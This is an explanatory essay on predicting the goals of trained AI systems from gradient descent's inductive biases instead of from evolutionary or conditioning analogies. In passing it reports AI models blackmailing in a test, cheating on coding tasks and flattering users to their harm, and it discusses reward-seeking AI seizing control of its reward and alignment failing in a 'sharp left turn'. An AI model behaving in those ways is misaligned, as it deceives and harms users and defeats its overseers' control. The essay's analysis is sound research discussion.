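# Predicting AI goals from the inductive biases of gradient descent instead of biological analogies

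## Why training data do not settle what a network will want

AI developers train a neural network on examples or rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line. People who work on AI safety want to know what the trained system's behaviour will be directed at in situations that its training never contained, because a capable system directed at the wrong thing could do a lot of damage. They often describe this as what the system "wants", a shorthand that implies nothing about feelings.

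Many of the best-known predictions about what a trained AI will pursue rest on analogies to how natural selection shaped human desires and how rewards shape animals' habits. A rival approach is to study the training procedure itself and work out which solutions it tends to reach among the many that fit the training data. These tendencies are called inductive biases.

### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. Once the parameters have values, the network computes one function, which might, for example, turn pictures into labels or camera images into movements. Researchers call a function from situations to actions a policy.

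Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. Each parameter has a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent computes these slopes, moves every parameter a small step against its slope, and repeats. With a slope of −2 and a step size of 0.1, the parameter goes up by 0.2. Computing the slopes on all the data at once takes a lot of computation, so developers usually estimate them from a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

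In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being given right answers, a program computes a numerical reward, and the updates make the actions that led to more reward more probable (people disagree about what this does to a system's goals). The training data are the system's own experience, so a robot that never turns left gathers no data about what lies to the left.

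### One reward record, three policies

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by reinforcement learning in a single building. On every run the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the red door. By an accident of the layout the red door is also the nearest door on every run, and nothing else in the building is red. After training, the robot heads straight for the correct door each time. At least three policies would have earned that record:

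- go to the red door;
- go to the nearest door;
- go to the nearest red thing.

They part as soon as the building changes.

| Situation | "Red door" | "Nearest door" | "Nearest red thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training building | red door | red door | red door |
| Blue door close by, red door far off | red door | blue door | red door |
| The same, with a red fire cabinet on the way | red door | blue door | fire cabinet |
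| Nothing red anywhere | unsettled | nearest door | unsettled |

A robot that delivers its parcel to the blue door still steers round the furniture and arrives promptly, but it goes to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

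More data would only partly fix this. A training building with a distant red door would rule out "nearest door", and a fire cabinet would rule out "nearest red thing". But neither would rule out "red door on weekdays" if all the training took place on weekdays. Any finite set of situations fits more than one goal. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, treat it as a trivial fact about learning in general that any number of rules fit given data perfectly and disagree elsewhere. Neural networks are flexible enough to learn many such rules, including "nearest door". Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly.

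Developers usually test a trained network on data held back from training, but this does not help either, because the held-back data normally come from the same source as the training data. All three robots would score 100% on further runs in the first building. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields, where a single training pipeline can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-back data but behave very differently in use.

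*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the problem. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, under every training distribution, both objectives have the same set of optimal policies. "Reward for the red door" and "reward for the nearest door" meet that definition in the first building. The paper's own example is an AI system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the system may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code has faults the engineer would miss.

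Friedl and colleagues use the definition to prove a lemma about training methods that may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, such a method may output an agent that pursues the different one outside those distributions. The lemma shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method does not favor some capable agents over others. Research on inductive bias investigates whether real training comes close to meeting that assumption.

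The puzzle is older than machine learning. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. The dots around the frog are quite often flies, and either aim would feed it equally well. Philosophers disagree about whether a frog or a network has an inner goal at all, but even if neither does, the question of which door the robot will go to in the second building still has an answer.

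Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small image-processing networks to find an object of fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then placed two objects in the maze, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one each agent reached first. The training reward did not determine these choices, but they were still predictable. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour, so an agent trained on red crosses would tend to choose crosses of other colours over red objects of other shapes, although its rewards had favoured neither.

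### What breaks the tie

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner end up with one solution when several fit the training data. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used the word bias for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Some inductive bias comes from restriction, which means that the network cannot compute certain solutions at all. If a robot's camera cannot tell red from blue, no setting of the parameters will produce "go to the red door" in a building where the doors differ only in being red or blue. The rest is preference, which means that the network could compute either policy but training produces one more often.

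A learner needs an inductive bias, meaning a preference among the functions that fit its data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares a simple function with a complicated one that fits the same data, and points out that the two cases are formally symmetric until someone adds a preference. Past experience cannot supply the original preference, because finding out which preferences have worked is itself a learning problem.

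A stripped-down version of the robot shows how a tie can break. Let it give each door the score

w₁ × red + w₂ × near,

where "red" is 1 for a red door and "near" is 1 for the nearest door, and both are otherwise 0. The robot walks to the door with the highest score. Training pushes the score of the correct door towards 1 and that of all other doors towards 0. In the first building the other doors are neither red nor nearest, so they score 0 whatever the weights. The correct door scores w₁ + w₂, and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The pair (1, 0) is a pure red-door robot and (0, 1) a pure nearest-door robot.

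If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), both slopes are −2, so a step of size 0.1 takes both weights to 0.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.36. The weights keep rising together and settle at (0.5, 0.5). With these weights, the distant red door and the nearby blue door in the second building get the same score.

If the camera registers redness as 2 instead of 1, the slope for w₁ is twice as steep and training ends at (0.4, 0.2). In the second building, the red door then scores 0.8 and the blue one 0.2. If the robot instead has the original camera and starts at (0, 1), the loss is already zero, so training leaves the weights unchanged and the robot always goes to the nearest door. The rewards were identical in all three cases, so the differences in behavior came from the sensor and the starting point.

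This toy example is an instance of a proven result, which Sterkenburg and colleagues credit to Zhang's group. In linear regression with at least as many input features as data points, SGD starting from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The last case shows that the starting point matters. Deep networks are not linear, and nobody has an equally tidy account of them. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes choosing an architecture or training method for a given dataset as still largely trial and error.

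A prediction that training will find the "simplest" policy has no content until the forecaster states how simplicity is measured. Whether "red door" is simpler than "nearest door", for example, depends on the language used to describe them. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a hypothesis that is short in one encoding can be long in another.

### A goal as a class of functions

A learned goal is what a trained system's behaviour is directed at across situations, including situations absent from training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a behavioural test of this kind: behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal inside. Many policies can pass the same test. One robot reaches the red door by the left corridor and another by the right. So a goal corresponds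 to a class G of functions, and the probability that training produces the goal is the sum

P(G) = Σ P(f), over all functions f in G.

The formula is trivial, but it forces a forecaster to commit to three things.

The probability of a goal depends partly on which robots are classed as having it. A robot that gives up on the red door beyond 200 metres could be included in the "red door" class or left out, and that choice can change the probability of the class a lot. Classes may also overlap, in which case the probabilities of the different goals add up to more than 1.

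Another is the set of situations in which networks are compared. If only the training building counts, "red door" and "nearest door" are the same class, and there is no question of which goal the network has. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes a parallel point about accuracy, that whether a solution generalises well depends partly on which new cases one tests. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, fix a list of test inputs in advance and count two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on the list. With yes-or-no answers and 100 test inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions among those that fit the training data. Brown and Young's 276 pairs of objects serve as a similar list for comparing goals.

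The candidates do differ in P(f), which Mingard and colleagues define as the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes f. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function it produces, and P(f) measures how much of the parameter space leads to f. Conditioning on the training data removes the functions that fail to fit and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, so the ratios among them stay the same. If "red door" starts with probability 0.002, "nearest door" with 0.006, and all other fitting policies together with 0.002, then after conditioning they have 20%, 60% and 20%.

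Developers find a network's parameters by running an optimiser, not by drawing them at random, so the distribution that matters is the one over trained networks. Mingard and colleagues estimated it for image and text classifiers by training between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each function appeared. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) expresses the probability that training ends in some region of parameter space as the region's volume, meaning its share of the initial distribution, multiplied by the average density that training gives it relative to that distribution. If nearest-door networks fill 1% of the volume and training lands there thirty times as often as random drawing would, the probability is 30%. A forecast from volume alone assumes that this relative density does not differ much between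 the rival goals.

Developers usually begin the later stages of training a language model with a network that has already learned from a great deal of text. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. A distribution measured on randomly initialized networks may therefore reveal little about pretrained ones.

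### Where predictions come from, and how to check them

To say anything about P(G) for a system that does not exist yet, a forecaster needs a source for the missing preference. One source is evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans who pursue many other things, and the forecaster reasons from that case to gradient descent. Another is the psychology of conditioning, which studies how animals learn to respond to cues that accompany rewards. The third is direct study of optimisers and architectures, by measurement or by proof. Forecasters can combine these approaches. For example, Brown and Young measured their agents directly, then built a predictive model of them inspired by Robert Rescorla's work on associative learning in animals.

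Whatever its source, a prediction about trained networks invites the same three questions:

- Did someone make it before seeing the result?
- Did it concern a goal, or only test accuracy?
- Did it hold?

The timing of a prediction matters because the data underdetermine theorists' explanations too. Once the robot has gone to the blue door, it is easy to explain why distance is "simpler" than colour, but it was also easy to argue the opposite. The distinction between goals and accuracy matters because classical learning theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and all three robots are perfectly accurate on that distribution.

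Brown and Young found that shape tended to outweigh colour in determining what their single-goal agents went for. This is reasonably good evidence that inductive biases can help predict goals. It is weakened by the fact that they present the result as agreeing with earlier research on the biases of image-processing networks, not as a forecast written down before the agents ran.

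## The case against reasoning from evolution and conditioning

Natural selection favoured the human ancestors who left the most surviving descendants, but it produced people who want food, friendship and sex for their own sake and who often use contraception. So a process can select for one thing over a long time and still produce creatures that want something else. By analogy, training an AI system on an objective need not produce a system that wants that objective.

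### Squirrels and sugar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give this argument its current form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, adds a mechanism. A squirrel that stored nuts because it wanted descendants would have to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they connect. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain capable of this. Mutation could produce an instinct to hide nuts much earlier, because the instinct required no understanding, and it spread because it helped straight away. Similarly, sweet food used to be nutritious, and nutrition helped people reproduce, so genes that made sugar pleasant spread. People still enjoyed sugar after they learned to manufacture sweets, even though sweetness no longer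 indicated healthy food.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work in much the same way, strengthening whatever improves behaviour soonest. They point to chatbots, which were often rewarded in training for flattering users and seem to have acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, even where it harms the user.

The book claims much more than that a mature AI's preferences need not match ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes it as calling those preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train the AI. Human history shows that a divergence can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen under a different process. The stronger claim therefore has to rest on the mechanism by which training shapes preferences.

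That mechanism depends on crude drives forming before the creature can understand the objective, and then persisting. Language models instead learn from a huge body of text first, and developers reward particular behaviour afterwards, when the network already has some grasp of what helping a person involves. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of genetic fitness, a concept that no genome contains. The essay also concedes that a network can represent a concept without the concept much influencing what it pursues. Still, squirrels lack the "right" goal partly because they cannot represent it, and that explanation does not apply to language models.

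Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not depend on biology. They observe that the training data fit "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say it was helpful" equally well. The example of the engineer who labels computer code has the same ambiguity.

### Pope's reply on sudden gains in capability

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects two inferences from evolution that people often conflate, one about sudden gains in capability and one about goals. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a scenario in which AI systems quickly become much more capable across many domains while the techniques that kept their behaviour acceptable stop working. The precedent is human civilisation, which developed rapidly in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, with little change to the brain.

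Pope explains the precedent by comparing the speeds of two kinds of learning. Selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain that learns during its owner's life. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the mix of genes once. In most animals, nearly everything the brain learns is lost at death, but human culture passes some of it on. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000, it accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The explanation requires only that humans began passing on some of what they learned, not that their brains suddenly improved.

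AI developers put most of their computation into a single large network, and SGD edits the network that will act. They do not, as evolution did, run a billion learning steps, delete the result and then make one small adjustment to the learning rule, so AI training has no comparable backlog of discarded learning. Pope discusses one method, model-agnostic meta-learning, that does nest one learning process inside another. Its inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, far below a ratio of a billion to one.

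He accepts that progress could be very fast if AI systems sped up AI research or sought out training data that improved them. But he thinks forecasters should study those mechanisms directly, because neither would suddenly put previously wasted learning to use.

### Pope's reply on goals

The argument about goals could succeed even if Pope were wrong about culture. Pope objects to the usual account, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in a modern environment full of sweets, because no individual human has lived in both environments. A modern human has a new brain that learns from birth in the modern environment, using its own reward signals and sensory prediction errors. In the delivery robot example, goal misgeneralisation involves moving one trained robot from the first building to the second. The human case is more like training a new robot in the second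 building with the same learning rule and finding that it behaves differently from the first.

Besides, the brain's own training signal doesn't include genetic fitness, so Pope thinks near-total divergence from fitness is easy to predict. According to a summary of his earlier essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he made the same complaint there, that selection had to work indirectly, through the genome, whereas AI researchers train the whole system directly.

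The reply is good but does not cover innate drives. Modern people learn which shops sell chocolate, but their liking for sugar is largely innate. Selection fixed that liking in one environment and it now operates in another, as the usual account says. The comparison with a relocated robot therefore still holds for innate drives, but it is doubtful whether a network's parameters resemble a genome.

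*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the parallel behind the analogy. Gradient descent and natural selection are both outer algorithms that edit an inner one. Gradient descent might edit an algorithm that plays Pac-Man, while natural selection edits the algorithm that runs in a brain. But the inner and outer algorithms do different jobs in the two cases, as a comparison of four processes shows.

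| Process | What it changes directly | Where the signal comes from | Who can choose the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | genome | reproductive success | nobody |
| Selective breeding | genome | the breeder's judgement | the breeder |
| Learning in one lifetime | connections in the brain | innate rewards, prediction errors | mostly fixed by the genome |
| Gradient descent | parameters of the acting network | loss or reward | the developer |

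Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between the first row and the last. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that selection has to produce an entire brain from a small, compressed genome, while gradient descent optimises every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this difference that selection can influence an animal's motives only coarsely. They compare it to tuning a program that in turn trains a network. Nobody would expect to predict the network's quirks from the objective used to tune the program, but that is little evidence about networks that developers train directly.

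### Whether the human case is evidence at all

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, thinks Pope claims far too much. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had advanced slowly over millions of years and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness above all else, they would take this as reassuring evidence about AI, so the opposite observation must be at least some evidence for concern. He is also not reassured by the idea that every human is a fresh training run. If a system's goals depend so heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, developers have reason to worry, since they change both with each new model.

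In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope restated his case in terms of probabilities. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Soares's argument requires the human leap in capabilities to be nearly certain if optimisation generally tends towards sharp left turns, and nearly impossible otherwise. Pope thinks the leap was nearly certain either way, because evolution failed to pass on what brains learned.

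The same reasoning applies to goals, and a made-up example shows that the two positions are more compatible than they sound. Suppose humans were 99% likely to end up wanting things other than fitness if training processes generally fail to instil their objectives, and 95% likely to do so even without that general tendency, because selection works through a genome. The actual outcome then multiplies the odds that the tendency exists by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If humans had instead wanted only fitness, the odds would have dropped to a fifth of their value (0.01/0.05). So Mowshowitz can be right that the other outcome would have been strong evidence, and Pope can be right that the actual one is almost no evidence. The disagreement depends on the 95% figure. If it were 50%, the human case would nearly double the odds.

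Choosing that number takes an understanding of human evolution, and Pope's account of that history can be challenged. Animals have more ways of passing on what they learn than he allows. For example, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. If animals could already pass on learning in these ways, the human leap may have had another cause. Perhaps culture became an evolutionary process of its own, with ideas competing and spreading across many brains. Speech does carry far more than imitation, which partly supports Pope. But his case for leaving evolution out requires both that we understand the mechanism behind the human leap and that AI development lacks it, and the first condition looks doubtful.

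The objection mainly weakens Pope's claim about capabilities. His claim about goals has a different problem. No animal's genome can specify learned goals, yet most animals still behave in ways that serve their fitness fairly well, so the genome alone cannot explain why humans diverged so far from this pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the difference was intelligence and the technological options it created. Pope would presumably answer that the modern environment supplies very different training data. Both changes occurred together in human history, so the historical record cannot separate their effects.

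### Mutation that amounts to gradient descent

The contrast between random mutation and directed gradient descent is weaker than it looks, though Pope has argued in a forum comment that optimisation that uses a system's internals controls the result better than optimisation that treats the system as a black box.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single network and a program that never computes a slope. At each step the program adds an independent random number, with mean zero and variance σ², to every parameter. If the loss does not rise, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a higher β means a stricter test. For small σ, the average movement per step is

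−(βσ²/2) × (slope of the loss).

This is gradient descent with step size βσ²/2, and each individual run adds random noise to it.

An example with one parameter shows why. Suppose the slope is 2, β is 10, and the mutation is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal chance. The downhill mutation always survives. The uphill one raises the loss by 0.02 and survives with probability e^(−0.2), about 0.82. The average move is therefore ½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.82 × 0.01 = −0.0009. The formula gives −0.001, and the gap closes as the mutations shrink.

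If β is infinite, the program keeps only changes that do not raise the loss. The average movement still points down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues simulated this case with a network of eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters learning a sine curve. Averaging 100 mutation runs gave essentially the same network as the matching form of gradient descent.

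The resemblance to gradient descent depends heavily on averaging. By the paper's formulas, a typical step in that network moves the parameters about 0.4σ down the slope and about 61σ in random directions, and the random part grows with the square root of the number of parameters. In another experiment, with finite β, individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs did. A black-box method can therefore follow the slope, but perhaps very inefficiently.

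Pope's main point still holds almost entirely, because the program mutates the weights of the very network that computes the output. It has no genome, and nothing learns between mutations. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's structure or a population of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Their result therefore answers the objection that evolution is misleading because mutation is random, but not the objection about what selection acts on. They also expect matching networks to generalise alike. If that is right, small mutations to a network's weights would share the inductive biases of gradient descent.

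### Dogs, pupils and unfalsifiable stories

Several critics want to replace natural selection with a better analogy. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding. Breeders choose the environment and the traits they reward, as AI developers do, and many modern breeds rarely attack humans unprompted. The essay draws only a limited conclusion from this, and imagines superintelligent dogs replacing humanity with more devoted owners. Breeding also shares a weakness with natural selection, because it acts on the genome, whereas human learning changes brain connections directly. Human learning is an imperfect analogy too, because nobody can choose what the brain finds rewarding, and brains often reward bullying and cheating.

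Barnett and colleagues prefer the comparison with human learning. A child who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very likely come to condemn it too, so in their view "you do get what you train for". But this example is selective, since cultures also try to raise children to be chaste or humble, with less consistent results. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, thinks gradient descent resembles evolution more than it resembles human learning, because deep learning has separate phases of training and use and requires an internet's worth of text. Each analogy gets some features right, but none provides a rule for telling which features matter for goals.

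Barnett and colleagues, writing on the website of the AI company Mechanize, complain more broadly that the book supports an extreme thesis with parables, and that its authors have always explained new evidence afterwards instead of predicting it. The book's online appendix lists cases meant to show "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that became extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all familiar human vices.

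This is largely fair as a complaint about forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that theory predicted for decades that AI systems would learn to win approval instead of doing good, but they give no dated forecast or probability. But the rival "human drives" theory has the same weakness. Humans do nearly everything, from charity to massacre, so almost any chatbot behaviour would fit it.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that some failures will not appear until systems are very capable, so demanding examples now would mean dismissing sound structural arguments. That is a reason to consider such arguments, but it does not show that any particular one is sound. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent could cause a disaster with ordinary selfish preferences. If so, evidence that chatbots have human-like vices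 is not very reassuring.

### What reward does to a network

The evolution analogy suggests that a trained system will not want its training objective, but the analogy with animal conditioning suggests that it will. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits because it wants biscuits. By analogy, an AI system that gets reward for good answers will come to want reward, and might one day take control of whatever issues the reward.

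Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the second idea in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A biscuit is something the dog can taste and already likes. The reward in reinforcement learning is a number that the training program uses to compute an update, and the network may never receive it as an input. In the simplest of the methods called policy gradients, the update is

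change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ is the parameters, α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action a that it took in situation s. The gradient ∇ is the direction that makes this action more probable, and the reward only multiplies the gradient.

Suppose a network chooses between left and right using two scores called logits. Both are 0, so each action has a probability of one half. The network happens to pick left and receives a reward of 1. The slope of the log probability of left is 0.5 with respect to the left logit and −0.5 with respect to the right one. With a step size of 0.1, the new logits are 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of left rises to about 52.5%. A reward of 3 would have moved the logits three times as far, and a reward of 0 would not have changed them.

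This calculation doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone want it. Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. For example, the two-weight delivery robot could start with both weights at 0 and choose at random between two doors. With the same step size, one rewarded trip to the door that is both red and nearest raises the weights on redness and nearness by 0.05 each. The reward affects the size of the update but not how it is divided between the two weights.

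On this argument, reward need not become a network's goal, but it still could. Suppose the first building had a lamp over whichever door was about to give a reward, and the robot's camera could see it. The robot would then have a third weight, for the lamp, and the same trip would raise that weight by 0.05 too. A network that can observe or infer what earns reward could therefore learn to pursue reward by the same rule that Turner describes. Some methods also build in a representation of reward. In Q-learning, the network predicts the future reward of each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest prediction.

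*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses Turner's point against the evolution argument. It compares the complaint that humans do not maximise genetic fitness to a complaint that a language model does not maximise its reward signal in every possible setting. Developers never wanted that from the model. They want it to be helpful and honest, and it could be both without maximising reward.

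### After the analogies

Suppose that all of these objections succeed. A forecaster who had raised the probability of "nearest door" from 60% to 90% because of what happened to humans should go back to 60%. The objections give no reason to go down to 5%. The same holds for Turner's argument, which removes a reason to expect reward-seeking without showing what a network will seek instead. (In 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose objected along similar lines to arguments that count possible goals.)

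*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even poor observations of how trained AI systems behave on unfamiliar inputs are now much better evidence than the analogy to evolution.

Pope predicts that alignment techniques will mostly keep working as capabilities improve, based on how training works and on experience with existing techniques. He writes that the main effect of training a model to do X in circumstance Y is to make it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. That seems right, but in the delivery robot's second building, the distant red door resembles the training target in colour, while the blue door resembles it in being closest. We can't use Pope's rule to predict which door the robot will choose until someone works out which resemblance the trained network will respond to.

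## Random networks as a forecast of trained ones

One way to predict what a network will respond to after training is to draw its parameters at random many times and record which function it computes each time. Some functions come up much more often than others. If gradient descent mostly finds these common functions, a forecaster can learn a lot about trained networks from untrained ones. Much of the evidence for this idea comes from a group at the University of Oxford, which has worked on it since 2018.

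### What a single unit prefers

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines how unevenly the parameter-function map divides the parameter space among functions. It uses the prior P(f), the chance that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f.

A single threshold unit with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. A function of these inputs is a truth table listing the outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and there are 16 possible tables.

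If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the point (w₁, w₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so each table's probability is its share of a circle. The input 00 always gives 0. The output for 10 depends on the sign of w₁, the output for 01 on the sign of w₂, and the output for 11 on the sign of their sum. Both weights are positive in a quarter of the circle, where the unit computes OR. Both are negative in another quarter, where the unit always outputs 0. In the other two quarters the weights have opposite signs, and each quarter splits in half depending on which weight is larger in magnitude. If w₁ is positive and larger, the unit copies x₁. If w₁ is positive and smaller, it computes "x₁ and not x₂". Each of these two tables covers an eighth of the circle, as do their mirror images for x₂. The other ten tables have probability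 zero.

Most networks also have a constant term b in each unit, so the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. If b is drawn from the same bell curve, the shares become areas on a sphere and change substantially.

| Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Share without b | Share with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | always 0 | 25% | 27.7% |
| 1111 | always 1 | 0 | 27.7% |
| 0011 | x₁ | 12.5% | 4.8% |
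| 0111 | OR | 25% | 4.2% |
| 0010 | x₁ and not x₂ | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| 0001 | AND | 0 | 1.5% |
| 0110 | XOR | 0 | 0 |

The unit never computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. To do so, it would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive, which makes their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, positive. It would also need b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or less, which makes the same sum zero or less. No weights meet both conditions. The unit therefore has both kinds of inductive bias, because it cannot compute XOR and it computes "always 0" about nineteen times as often as AND.

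Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without b, every possible number of 1s in the truth table is equally likely, however many inputs the unit has. In the example above, tables with zero, one, two and three 1s each add up to a quarter of the space. With seven inputs, "always 0", the only table with no 1s, would take 1/128 of the space, which is a very large share for one table.

### Ten billion random networks

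Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from inputs to output, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers randomly sampled up to ten billion settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas ten billion samples would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all functions were equally likely.

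Ranked from most to least frequent, the functions closely followed the formula

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸),

where r is the rank. The formula has nothing to adjust. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, the second half of that, and the third a third of it. If it holds all the way down the list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. That last figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can only reveal functions with a probability of around one in ten billion or more. Drawing the parameters from other bell curves, or from a uniform distribution, hardly changed the curve.

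The frequent functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues had reason to expect this from a bound that two of them had derived with Kamaludin Dingle for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f (this b is unrelated to the unit's constant term). If a is 1, every ten extra bits of description reduce the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 1,024.

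Bounds of this type rest on a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the parameters could in principle work out how often every function turns up, then give the frequent ones short code words and the rare ones long code words, as Morse code does with letters. A function that turns up once in every 1,024 draws would get a code word of about 10 bits. Its shortest description therefore cannot be much longer than 10 bits plus a description of the network, which is short. So a function that takes at least 100 bits to describe cannot turn up anywhere near that often.

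The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare or absent. XOR has a very short description, but the single unit never computes it. The bound also doesn't prove that any particular map favours simple outputs, since a map that produced all outputs equally often would satisfy it too. It applies only if the map is simple compared with its typical outputs, has many more inputs than outputs, is nonlinear, and does not produce mainly pseudorandom results. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, though they call the last one the least understood.

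Still, this was a real prediction, because the bound had already worked for maps as different as RNA folding and a formula for pricing options before anyone applied it to neural networks. It predicted which functions random networks compute, which does not by itself predict what trained networks do.

### Which kind of simple?

The theoretical version of the bound uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the truth table. Nobody can compute this in general, because confirming that no shorter program prints the same table would require knowing what every shorter program eventually prints. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which.

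Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly replaced it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind common file formats such as ZIP. They list the network's 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s. The algorithm reads along the string and starts a new "word" whenever it meets a pattern that it has not seen before. The complexity of a string of length n is

log₂(n) × (words read forwards + words read backwards) / 2,

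except that strings with only 0s or only 1s get log₂(n). For 128 outputs, log₂(n) is 7, so "always 0" has complexity 7, and a function that needs twelve words in each direction has complexity 84.

This is a reasonable stand-in, but it misses some simple patterns. If the inputs are in counting order, a function that copies the first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. If the inputs are shuffled, the same function looks almost random. The digits of π would also score as complex, though a short program prints them. Such a measure leaves a lot out even for the single unit. AND and OR have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, because reversing the string for AND and swapping its 0s and 1s gives the string for OR, but the unit with a constant term computes OR almost three times as often.

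Valle Pérez and colleagues checked several other complexity measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. All of them correlated with probability and with each other, but they differed on some functions. The Oxford group takes the correlations as a sign that the choice of measure is not fundamental.

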